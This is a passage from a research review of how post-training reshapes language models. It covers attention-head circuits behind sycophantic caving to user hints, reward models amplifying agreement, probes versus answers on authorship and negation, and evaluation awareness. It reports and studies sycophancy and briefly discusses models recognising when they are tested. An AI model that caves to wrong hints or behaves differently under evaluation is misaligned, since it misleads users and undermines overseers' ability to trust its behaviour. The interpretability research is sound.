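Gupta and colleagues copied the old weights back into selected heads or a whole attention layer, and caving changed little. It rose from 80 per cent to 81 to 82 per cent in Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, and fell from 100 per cent to between 95 and 99 per cent in Gemma 2 2B. If alignment had built cue-following into these heads, restoring their old weights should have reduced caving more.

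Copying early layers from the SFT checkpoint into the Llama base model had a much larger effect. Copying only the MLPs of the first two layers raised its caving in chat format from 21 to 57 per cent, and copying the first 12 layers in full raised it to 90 per cent. Accuracy without a cue also rose, from 3 per cent to 22 per cent with the two MLPs and 72 per cent with the 12 layers, so the layers that made the model cave also enabled it to answer questions in the chat template.

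A standard comparison can therefore mislead. Researchers often test a base model and its post-trained version in the same chat template, which the base model was not trained to use. Four of the six base models in the study got only 11 to 16 per cent of the questions right in that format. A model that answered A to every question would be right whenever A was correct and would never cave, so it could look immune to cues on the few questions left for the comparison. The result is very different in plain text, which both models can process. The table gives caving rates in per cent on questions that both versions answered correctly without the cue.

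| Model | Plain text: base | Plain text: post-trained | Chat format: base | Chat format: post-trained | Questions (plain / chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.9 | 62.4 | 0 | 62.2 | 93 / 37 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.5 | 25.1 | 2.0 | 37.3 | 207 / 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.1 | 58.4 | 0 | 47.5 | 173 / 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8 | 19.3 | 45.9 | 14.5 | 254 / 207 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.8 | 7.8 | 20.5 | 14.8 | 294 / 88 |
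| OLMo 2 7B | 33.1 | 43.0 | 19.4 | 77.4 | 142 / 31 |

In chat format, post-training seems to increase caving in four models. In plain text, the increase appears only in OLMo 2, and it isn't statistically significant when the researchers score the generated text instead of the letter probabilities. Qwen2.5-7B is a useful check because its base model can handle the chat template. Post-training lowers its caving by about the same amount in both formats.

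The plain-text rates show how the two sets of weights respond to the same readable input, but people normally use an assistant in chat format, so the chat-format rates are closer to what a user of the finished model would see. In plain text, base models' letter probabilities matched the answers they generated in only 60 to 93 per cent of cases, although scoring the generated answers instead did not alter the direction of any change.

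Some of the same researchers had earlier concluded otherwise. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported that hints generally sway base models much less than tuned models, and attributed the susceptibility largely to alignment tuning. The format problem may account for part of that finding. Results from Yao and colleagues, who tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, support the later view. Claims in the prompt swayed every base model, and a claim from a professor had more effect than one from an unreliable source. The sources had the same order of influence in post-trained models.

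### What activates the heads in chat format

Since the base models already have the heads, Gupta and colleagues asked how little training would make the Llama base model cave in chat format. They fine-tuned it with LoRA for 50 steps on 200 ordinary assistant examples, without cues, from Tülu 3's SFT data. On 400 cued prompts where Llama 3.1 8B Instruct caves, the fine-tuned model chose the cued option 86 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on which 200 examples it was trained on. The full SFT checkpoint, trained on 939,000 examples, chose it 80 per cent of the time.

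The comparison somewhat overstates how well the small runs reproduce the full SFT checkpoint's susceptibility to hints. The percentages include prompts that the model would have got wrong without a hint, and a model that can answer fewer questions correctly is easier to sway. Without a hint, the small runs answered only 48 to 54 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 73 per cent for the full checkpoint. But the small runs also matched the full checkpoint's susceptibility, 0.47, on a set of questions chosen without regard to any model's answers.

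Patching the top eight heads from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct undid 54 to 73 per cent of the caving in the small models, while patching random heads undid at most 3 per cent. Much of the new behaviour therefore runs through the existing circuit. Training on 200 examples of code instead of conversation raised caving to between 81 and 91 per cent, so the conversational content was probably not responsible. However, patching the same heads undid only 37 to 58 per cent of the caving in the code models. The experiment also worked in Gemma 2 2B, but the tuned model answered only 29 per cent of the test questions correctly without a cue.

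Even a base model with no post-training gave in to hints more often when the researchers put eight generic exchanges between a user and an assistant before the question. On 383 questions fixed in advance, the exchanges raised its susceptibility in chat format from 0.06 to 0.14. When the researchers wrote the same exchanges as plain question-and-answer pairs, without the user and assistant markers, susceptibility was 0.04. Of the 41 prompts that the model answered correctly with either version, it gave in on 46 per cent after the exchanges with role markers and on none after the others. The researchers chose this last comparison after seeing the data, and the prompts come from only 11 questions.

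A single vector had an even larger effect. The researchers averaged each model's layer 12 residual stream at the last token of prompts without cues, then subtracted the base model's average from the SFT checkpoint's. With this vector added, the base model chose the cued option on 87 per cent of the test prompts, compared with 78 per cent for the SFT checkpoint and 18 per cent for the base model with a random vector. With the same vector but no cue, the base model answered only 40 per cent of the questions correctly, about half the SFT checkpoint's rate.

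These results are an example of selection. The base model already follows cues in plain text, and a small amount of assistant training makes the chat template trigger the same behaviour. This can happen even if nothing in the training data rewards agreement.

### Stronger cues after reinforcement learning

Gupta and colleagues next compared each DPO checkpoint with the final checkpoint trained from it by reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in susceptibility. The graded cues are suggestions of different strengths, such as a hedged guess or a plain opinion. The held-out cues are two types that were not used to find the circuit.

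| Model | Graded cues | Four main cue types | Held-out cues | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.074 | +0.053 | +0.036 | +0.116 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +0.075 | +0.050 | +0.071 | +0.045 |
| OLMo 2 13B | +0.015 | +0.009 | – | – |
| OLMo 2 32B | +0.031 | +0.036 | – | – |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.001 | – | – | – |

Susceptibility rose in 12 of the 13 tests, and 11 of the rises remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Confidence on the questions without cues did not change reliably, so the models did not simply become less sure of their answers. The researchers had fixed decision rules in advance for only four of the tests. They also had only one released checkpoint per stage, so they could not measure how much the rise would vary between training runs.

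The exception, Tülu 3 70B, is weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning has the same effect in large models. Its final training stage hardly changed the model, with a relative change in weights 45 times smaller than in the same stage at 8B.

The rises are small compared with the differences between recipes. Meta's instruction-tuned model starts from the same Llama 3.1 8B base as Tülu 3, but its susceptibility is 0.15 to 0.16 lower than the final Tülu 3 model's. This gap is two to three times the increase from reinforcement learning in Tülu 3 8B on the same sets of questions.

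To find where in the network the rise comes from, the researchers swapped attention patterns between the DPO and final checkpoints of each model, Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, in the six layers just below the lowest reader. For suggested answers, the swap moved each checkpoint's susceptibility 72 to 73 per cent of the way to the other's in Tülu 3, and 61 to 62 per cent in OLMo 2. Answers to questions without cues stayed correct.

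The researchers had required that swapping this middle band move more than twice as much of the difference as swapping any control set of layers outside the band and the reader layers. OLMo 2 passed, but Tülu 3 failed because two random control sets moved 63 to 74 per cent. Both sets included layer 17, which contains the main writer. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each model that excluded the middle band, the readers and the writer, and all of them moved less than 30 per cent in either direction. In Tülu 3, swapping layer 17 alone moved 64 to 68 per cent, and swapping it together with the middle band moved 88 to 89 per cent.

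The second set of controls makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of the network would have the same effect. But the decision to treat layer 17 separately was based on the first results, and the second controls used the same questions. For Tülu 3, the results support the claim that the difference acts through the middle layers and the writer's layer, not through the middle layers alone. The swap also worked for the held-out cue types, where it moved 48 to 78 per cent of the difference in the three cases that had a measurable difference.

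When the researchers exchanged queries, keys and values separately, the queries alone moved 54 to 57 per cent of the difference in OLMo 2, so reinforcement learning mainly changed the queries at the last positions. In Tülu 3, each of the three moved between a third and a half. Changing attention at the reader heads alone had a limited effect on susceptibility. When the researchers scaled these heads' attention to the cue to match the other checkpoint's level, susceptibility moved just over a third of the way towards that checkpoint in OLMo 2 and not at all in Tülu 3.

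The same six layers already affect cue-following before post-training. In the Llama base model, given plain text, susceptibility was 0.05 with the layers' attention to the cue removed, 0.18 with that attention at its natural strength, and 0.23 at four times that strength.

### Opinion heads before and after instruction tuning

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B with a different method. They used three prompts to separate the effect of a user's opinion from how the model ordinarily picks an answer. The first contained a question that the model answers correctly, such as one with the answer (D) Helium. The second added the opinion that the answer is (B) Hydrogen. The third contained no opinion but swapped the letters, so that (B) stood for Helium. The model answers (B) to both the second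 and third prompts, but this is a mistake only in the second.

They then patched the residual stream at the last token from the first prompt into each of the others, one layer at a time. With swapped letters, this restored the original answer only from layer 17 onwards. With the opinion, it began to restore the answer at around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer. In Tülu 3, which has the same architecture and base model, the middle band is layers 10 to 15 and the main writer is in layer 17. So the effect of reinforcement learning that Gupta and colleagues measured falls in the layers where the opinion arrives and where retrieval begins.

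Chen and colleagues found a small set of early heads that carry the opinion and a later set that retrieves the answer. Patching the four strongest opinion heads cut sycophantic answers on the selected questions from 100 to 13.5 per cent. In the Llama base model, seven of the top ten opinion heads and nine of the top ten retrieval heads were the same as in the instruction-tuned model. Chance would give about 0.2 shared heads in each case. The retrieval heads had almost the same effect in both models, but the instruction-tuned model's ten strongest opinion heads had more than twice the effect in that model that they had in the base model.

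This looks like strengthening, with two reservations. First, the base model was given plain text and the tuned model a chat template, so the input differed as well as the weights. The unchanged retrieval heads are evidence against a general distortion, but the template could still affect how the opinion reaches the last token. Second, the measure is a fraction of the opinion's total influence, so the opinion heads can carry a larger share even in a model that gives in to the opinion less often. The plain-text rates for Llama suggest that the tuned model does give in less often.

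Attention heads can persist while the behaviour changes considerably. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports that sycophancy fell tenfold between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, although the heads that signal a false statement remained. Such heads help limit sycophancy. Silencing them in Gemma 2 2B raised it from 28 to 81 per cent and left factual accuracy almost unchanged.

### Outside multiple choice

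The cue-following circuit explains much less when the model writes its answer freely. On open trivia questions with a stated user belief, Gupta and colleagues reversed only 15.6 per cent of the wrong answers in Gemma 2 2B by patching the heads they had identified, and 7.1 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, barely more than with random heads. Chen and colleagues also used trivia questions and found that eight of the ten most important opinion heads were the same as in multiple choice. The two findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues' result shows which early heads matter most, but not how much of the behaviour they account for together, and it concerns only the first token of a short answer.

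When a user objects to an answer without proposing another, as in "Are you sure?", Chen and colleagues found that only four of the top ten heads were the same as when a user states an opinion. Several of the others encode the original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. Gupta and colleagues patched the cue-following heads in cases where the model retracted its answer after such an objection. This reversed 75 per cent of the retractions in Gemma 2 2B, but only 44 per cent in Llama, which was below their pass mark of 50 per cent.

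Retraction seems to have a different origin. Yao and colleagues found that base models largely keep their answer after a bare objection, while every post-trained checkpoint drops it more often, however firmly it held the answer. So we can't conclude that all sycophancy comes from pretraining just because the circuit for following hints does.

The causal evidence about reinforcement learning is even narrower. It rests on one pair of checkpoints in each of two pipelines, at 7B and 8B, and on 57 and 54 questions. Gupta and colleagues list all thirteen of the rules they had set in advance that their results failed to meet. Their log of the rules has no external timestamps.

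### Whether reward models teach agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy starts with reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score responses. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this would increase agreement with false beliefs. In the idealized case, training against a reward $r$ reweights the starting model's responses:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r(x,y)},$$

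where $k$ is the strength of the optimization. If the starting model agrees with the user's false belief with probability $p$, and agreeing responses earn $\Delta$ more reward on average than correcting ones, then for small $k$ the probability of agreement changes by about

$$k\, p\,(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

With $p = 0.3$, $\Delta = 1$ and $k = 0.5$, agreement rises by about 0.1. If the starting model never agrees, the change is zero, so even on this account training amplifies an existing tendency.

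Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour agreement by having them score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses then increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. This variation fits the older results in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), where two forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning against a preference model and a third showed no clear trend.

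This mechanism does not easily explain why susceptibility rises in the last stage of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, where the reward comes from checking whether an answer is correct. Reinforcement learning may make models use everything in the prompt more, including hints. Right and wrong hints do seem to affect answers through the same pathway. When Gupta and colleagues reduced attention to the cue to a tenth in Gemma 2 2B, they removed 75 per cent of the caving that wrong cues caused, but also 76 per cent of the accuracy gained from correct ones. No experiment has yet tested whether greater use of the prompt explains the rise in susceptibility.

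Behavioural tests across stages also suggest that preference training contributes less to sycophancy than the usual explanation holds. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) applied three sycophancy tests to each stage of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The SFT checkpoints already scored at least 92 per cent as high as the preference-trained ones, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. From preference training to the final RLVR checkpoint, scores rose in five of six comparisons, though by no more than 1.5 percentage points in Tülu 3. The largest increase was in how often OLMo 3 agreed with a user's opinions, which rose from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent.

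An average score can hide changes in which answers a hint sways. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares this pattern across 29 model lineages, on a scale where 1 means the pattern of the released model. Base models had a median of 0.03. The SFT checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 scored 0.39 to 0.89, and DPO checkpoints generally scored 0.78 to 0.97. Later reinforcement learning usually changed little, although it produced most of the pattern in OLMo 2 32B. Pretraining may therefore supply the heads that let a hint sway an answer, while SFT and DPO largely determine on which questions that happens.

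## What a model represents and what its answer uses

A model that follows a wrong hint can still have the right answer in its activations. Here, a model represents a property if researchers can decode it from the model's activations, usually with a linear probe. Readout is the step from the activations to the answer, and a model reads out a property if its answer depends on that property. Post-training can change either the representation or the readout. In the Rome example, SFT might change the states at the words "Rome is in France", or it might leave those states unchanged and change how later positions use them.

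### Why a probe can succeed where the answer fails

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the property, since later layers may ignore it or rely on a different direction. A probe that is more accurate than the model's answers also doesn't show that information was lost before the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample that also applies to the Rome prompt. Suppose the logit of "False" is always 0, while the logit of "True" is −2 for false statements and −1 for true ones. The model always answers "False", so it gets every true statement wrong, while a probe on the last hidden state could classify all of them correctly. But the logits contain the same information, since a cut-off of −1.5 on the "True" logit would separate true statements from false ones perfectly.

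To test whether information was really lost between the final state and the answer, they fitted one decoder to the final state and another to the logits of the possible answers. At the end of pretraining in Pythia-1.4B, the two decoders did about equally well on 193 trials that the model got wrong, with a difference in log loss of −0.007 (95 per cent interval −0.179 to 0.162). The decoders were trained on only 20 examples per class, so the test could have missed a modest difference.

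### Sensitivity and bias

The model in this counterexample separates true from false statements but has an extreme bias towards one answer. Signal detection theory, which comes from psychology, measures the two separately. Sensitivity is

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Suppose a judge has to pick out texts written by an AI. If it answers "AI" for 69 per cent of AI texts (hits) and 31 per cent of human texts (false alarms), $d'$ is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. If it answers "AI" for 90 per cent of both, $d'$ is 0 despite the strong bias. If it answers "AI" for 40 per cent of AI texts and 60 per cent of human texts, $d'$ is −0.25 − 0.25 = −0.5. A negative value means that the judge distinguishes the texts but in the wrong direction. Bias alone can't cause this, because it shifts the judgment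 of every text the same way.

Laubrock uses this measure to compare six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer for more than 95 per cent of the texts, so hit rates would have been of little use. He therefore scores each text by the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human", and calculates AUC, the share of pairs of one AI and one human text in which the AI text scores higher. Sensitivity ($d'$) is then $\sqrt{2}\, z(\text{AUC})$. An AUC of 0.76 gives a $d'$ of 1, and an AUC of 0.36 gives −0.5. The results therefore describe how a model ranks the texts, not how many it would label correctly.

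### Judging who wrote a text

The texts are in German and come from three collections: 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of local newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Each collection pairs human texts with AI texts on the same topics. Probes on the models' activations separated human from AI texts well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. But classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well, so the probes may have decoded little more than differences in vocabulary and style.

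The models' answers were far worse. The table gives their sensitivity before and after post-training, with the same plain-text prompt for both versions.

| Model | Chats | Newspaper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
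| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

Sensitivity fell by 0.34 on average across the six model families, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.56. When Laubrock added two other wordings of the prompt, the average fall was 0.29. Individual cells of the table are less reliable, since only 8 of the 18 showed a decrease with all three prompts.

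Where Laubrock could compare stages, most of the change came with SFT. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2 went from −0.12 to −0.50 after SFT, then to −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 after reinforcement learning. Putting 16 labeled examples in the prompt helped most of the models, but the post-trained model still did worse than its base model in all five comparisons.

A negative value may arise because the model applies one rule to every collection. This is a simpler explanation than the model identifying the AI texts and then saying the opposite. Properties that mark AI writing in a newspaper can mark human writing in a chat, so the same rule can put a model above chance on one collection and below it on another. In the Gemma and Qwen models, a probe trained on the newspaper segments separated the chats in the wrong direction, with a $d'$ of about −0.5.

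Post-training also changed how strongly the models responded to a stated base rate. When the stated share of AI-written texts rises from 20 to 80 per cent, an ideal judge shifts its log-odds for every text by ln 16 = 2.77. The base models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40, while five of the six post-trained models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93. Part of this increase arose because the post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general.

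Nobody outside the project can check the authorship results on the original texts. The students who wrote the chats have not yet been asked to consent to publication, the newspaper texts are confidential, and the textbooks are under copyright.

### Early weights, later positions

The change in readout appears to start in the early layers rather than in the last ones, close to the answer. Laubrock combined layers from the base and SFT checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Apertus and tested the resulting models on the textbook summaries. With the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model, Apertus scored 0.59, at least as high as the base model's 0.43. With the first 8 layers from the SFT model and the rest from the base model, it scored −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first 6 SFT layers were enough to produce the whole decline.

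Early layers therefore carry the change, but stitching also has its own effects. The second Apertus hybrid did worse than both of its parents, including the SFT model, which scored −0.04. On a control task about the truth of varied facts, hybrids stayed close to their parents' range. But the models were far above chance on that task, so a small disturbance was less likely to reorder texts than it would be near chance. On the chats, using early layers from the base model removed most or all of the effect of SFT, but using the first 8 layers from the SFT model did not produce it.

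Laubrock used patching to trace the change to the question and answer cue in the prompt. Moving the Apertus SFT model's states at those positions into the base model after layer 16 lowered sensitivity to −0.42, while moving its states at the text tokens left sensitivity at 0.43. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. These findings are compatible with the stitching result, because an early layer's weights act at every position, including the question.

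By layer 16, however, the later positions have already received information from the text through the lower layers, so a null result at layer 16 doesn't show that the text states are irrelevant. In Apertus, moving the SFT model's text states in the lower layers transferred 22 to 46 per cent of the decline, but in OLMo 2, moving them transferred none of it at any layer.

At the text tokens, a probe trained on the base model's activations worked almost as well on the post-trained model's, and vice versa, with an average drop of at most 0.15 in $d'$. At the last position, the drop reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. The small drop at the text tokens is informative mainly for the chats, because probes for the other two collections often already had the maximum $d'$.

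### The opposite result for negated statements

Laubrock repeated the analysis with public data, 748 pairs of negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." This time, post-training improved the answers of four models. The highest possible $d'$ for this many pairs is 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base | Answer, base | Answer, SFT | Answer, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
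| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | – | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | – | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | – | 4.54 |

The Apertus base model ranked the true statement above the false one in only about 27 per cent of pairs, even though a probe could decode whether each statement was true. The values for the Gemma base models are less certain because these models assigned at most a third of their probability to the two answer words.

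The base models of OLMo 2 and Apertus may have ignored the word "not". Laubrock trained a probe on plain statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to negated ones. In the base models, the probe separated true from false negated statements in the wrong direction (−1.28 and −1.43), as it would if it registered only whether the city and country belong together. After SFT, the same kind of probe scored 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 3.05 in Apertus, so the representation at the last position had changed. A probe trained directly on negated statements did equally well before and after SFT, but it was already at its maximum and couldn't have shown an improvement.

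Stitching placed this change in the middle layers, mainly 9 to 16. In OLMo 2, much of it was in the representation of the statement. Moving only the SFT model's states at the statement tokens into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82 per cent of the improvement, so the base model's upper layers could already use the new states. The figure was still 75 per cent when the statement came before the question. In that order the question can't affect the states at the statement tokens, so SFT must have changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement. In the other three models that Laubrock traced, moving these states transferred at most 19 to 45 per cent of the improvement, depending on the model. In all four models, the positions after the statement carried the improvement from about the middle of the network onward.

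### What 2,000 examples can do

The SFT data could explain why authorship and negation went in opposite directions. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations that OLMo 2 was fine-tuned on and found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. A pattern search can miss requests with unusual wording, and a correlation across two datasets is weak evidence, so he also ran a training experiment.

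He fine-tuned five versions of the OLMo 2 base model with LoRA on 20,000 conversations from that mixture. For four of them, the training data also included about 2,000 judgments of German news texts. In one of the four, the more formal texts were labeled "AI" regardless of who wrote them. In another, the question was about the topic instead of the author. The table gives the sensitivity of the answers, averaged over three runs.

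| Added judgments | New texts of the same kind | Newspaper | Textbook | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Authorship, correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Authorship, labels by formality | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Authorship, random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Topic | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels made the answers much better on newspaper and textbook texts but worse than chance on the chats. The training had changed which information the answers depended on, but a probe could still decode who had written the chats about as well as in the base model, at 1.32 compared with 1.42.

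Laubrock tested this explanation message by message. He trained a probe on the base model to recognize AI-written news, then applied it unchanged to the chats. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Classifiers based on words or letter sequences in the news had correlations of only 0.32 to 0.43 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels. Fine-tuning seems to have made the answer depend on a signal for AI-written news that the base model already represented, even on chats, where the signal is misleading.

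The experiment doesn't explain the decline in the released models. The official SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 scored −0.54 on the newspaper segments and −0.50 on the summaries, but training on the 20,000 conversations without added judgments left the model near its starting level. The cause could be the rest of the data, training all the weights instead of a LoRA, or both.

### Knowledge, truth and confidence

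*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base and post-trained models on factual knowledge, truth, refusal and confidence. The comparisons mainly use Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, each with an instruction-tuned version and a version post-trained only with SFT.

To study knowledge, they used pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They patched states from the true statement into the false one, one layer and token at a time, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE" to map the influential positions in each model. In the Llama family, the maps of base and post-trained models correlated at 0.979 to 0.998. The same held for facts that appear in the SFT data.

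Du and colleagues conclude that post-training leaves facts stored in the same places, but their test makes some agreement between the maps from before and after post-training likely. The two statements differ only in the city, so patching the city's position in an early layer more or less replaces one city with the other. This should work in any model that can answer the question. Du and colleagues also set the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, which hides small differences.

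Patching states from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed. The researchers interpret this as a sign that post-training adds new knowledge representations to the old ones. It could also mean that the post-trained model encodes the same facts in a form that the base model's later layers can't use. Loos and Eberle found a similar asymmetry when they exchanged stored states for a skill that the base model lacked.

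Du and colleagues found that the truth direction was very similar in base and post-trained models, and that steering with one model's direction also worked in the other. The refusal direction changed more. The truth result seems to conflict with Laubrock's finding that a truth probe changed sign on negated statements after SFT. But the studies used different models, and Du and colleagues put four solved examples before each statement, which may have shown the base model how to treat the question. A direction can also stay the same for plain statements while the model changes how it combines a fact with a negation.

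Du and colleagues examined whether entropy neurons explain the difference in confidence between base and post-trained models. These neurons have large output weights but hardly favour any particular token. They act through the final rescaling step, shrinking all the logits together, which makes the probabilities more even. Base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, so Du and colleagues conclude that these neurons don't account for the difference. However, overlap alone would not rule out that the same neurons are more active in one of the models.

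### Remembering what the prompt said

In these experiments the property is a fact about the world or the origin of a text. Ravulapalli and Chadha study information that exists only in the prompt. Their prompts assign a task to each of several names, add distracting text and then ask which task was assigned to one of the names. They ran 400 trials on each of the four public checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B.

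| Checkpoint | Wrong answers per 400 |
|---|---|
| Base | 194 |
| SFT | 58 |
| DPO | 49 |
| Final (RLVR) | 48 |

Most of the improvement came with SFT. Probe accuracy also rose at that stage, from 0.787 to 0.953, and then levelled off. The probe's ranking of the possible tasks became more like the model's own, with the rank correlation rising from 0.367 to 0.667. Unlike in the authorship case, the information became easier to decode as the answers improved. These results don't show whether better representation caused the better answers, because Ravulapalli and Chadha did not swap states between the checkpoints. Their public release does not include the raw data for this comparison.

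Comparing checkpoints with a single probe can be misleading. In the code version of OLMo 3 RL-Zero, the score of a probe fitted once to the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during training. When probes were refitted at each checkpoint, the score fell only to 0.792. About half of the apparent loss arose because the old probe no longer matched the model.

SFT also seems to matter most for evaluation awareness, the representation of whether the model is being tested. *Evaluation awareness in language models* (Heidari et al., 2026), which Laubrock cites, tracked this representation across the published checkpoints of one model. The base model already had it, and SFT amplified it. A stronger representation doesn't by itself mean that the model behaves differently when tested, because that depends on readout, or whether the model's answer uses the representation.

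### SFT and DPO compared by subspace

Comparing public checkpoints can't separate the effect of a training method from the effects of its data and its place in the training sequence. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B themselves in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, using SFT or DPO to increase or reduce two behaviours, sycophancy and getting stuck in repetition.

For each checkpoint they selected the MLP neurons that best predict the behaviour and found the main directions in which these neurons vary together. Those directions span a subspace. If the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ are perpendicular unit vectors for the $r$ main directions in two checkpoints, the overlap is

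$$S = \frac{1}{r}\,\lVert U_a^\top U_b \rVert_F^2,$$

which is the average squared cosine of the angles between the subspaces. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For two single directions, an angle of 30° gives 0.75 and an angle of 15° gives 0.93.

Averaged over both behaviours and both directions of training, the subspace's overlap with the base model's was 0.745 after SFT and 0.939 after DPO. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the internal structure behind a behaviour, while DPO mostly changes how the model uses the existing structure. Applying DPO after SFT did not bring the subspace back towards the base model's.

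But SFT changed sycophancy much more than DPO did. The probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.886 after SFT towards sycophancy and 0.442 after SFT away from it, compared with 0.370 and 0.342 for DPO. Models trained with DPO to repeat themselves had a slightly lower repetition rate (0.403) than those trained not to (0.434). DPO may therefore have preserved the subspace because it had little effect. A fair test would compare SFT and DPO checkpoints whose behaviour had changed equally. "Rewrite" is also a strong word for the SFT result, since the base model's subspace still separated examples with and without the behaviour 81 to 97 per cent as well as the SFT model's own subspace did.

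### The superficial alignment hypothesis

These studies are relevant to the influential superficial alignment hypothesis of Chunting Zhou and colleagues (2023). Laubrock describes it as the claim that a model acquires its knowledge during pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it which formats to use. In support, he cites work showing that a suitable prompt or a few well-chosen examples can produce much of an assistant's behaviour in a base model. He also cites evidence that the gains from post-training keep growing with the amount of fine-tuning data, which complicates the hypothesis.

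The evidence on knowledge mostly agrees with the hypothesis. Probes could decode the truth of negated statements in all six base models, and the truth direction remained after post-training in Llama and Mistral. In OLMo 2, 2,000 examples were enough to make the model use information about authorship that it already represented.

The claim about formats is harder to defend, because taking account of the word "not" is part of understanding a statement. It is plausible that SFT only taught Apertus what a true-or-false question requires, since most of the change in that model occurs after the statement. That explanation doesn't fit OLMo 2, where SFT changed the encoding of the statement before the model reached the question.

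A model can keep its knowledge through post-training while its answers become much better or much worse. The first 8 layers of the Apertus SFT model were enough to wipe out the base model's ability to judge authorship, and SFT raised the share of negated pairs that the same base model ranked correctly from about a quarter to nearly all. The word "superficial" is therefore also misleading in suggesting a small change near the output.

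The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged the negated statements perfectly. Laubrock suspects that their pretraining data included instruction-like material, as is documented for OLMo 3. If he is right, whether a skill counts as learned in pretraining depends partly on when the developer trained the model on the relevant data.

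## Features that seem to appear only after post-training

Probes and patching start from a property or behaviour the researcher has chosen, so they are unlikely to reveal changes nobody thought to look for. Heads and MLPs are also coarse units, since the same component can perform different functions in two checkpoints. Researchers therefore also compare features, which are directions in activation space that each correspond to a recognizable property, such as "the user wants a summary". An algorithm learns these directions from unlabeled activations, and researchers then identify what activates each one.

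A feature found only in the tuned model may not be something that training added, because crosscoders can produce this result even when both models have the feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this error accounted for about two-thirds of the apparently new features in one comparison.

### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

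A model can represent more features than its residual stream has dimensions, as long as only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover them by rewriting each activation $h$ as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

$$f_j = \text{ReLU}(e_j \cdot h + b_j), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j.$$

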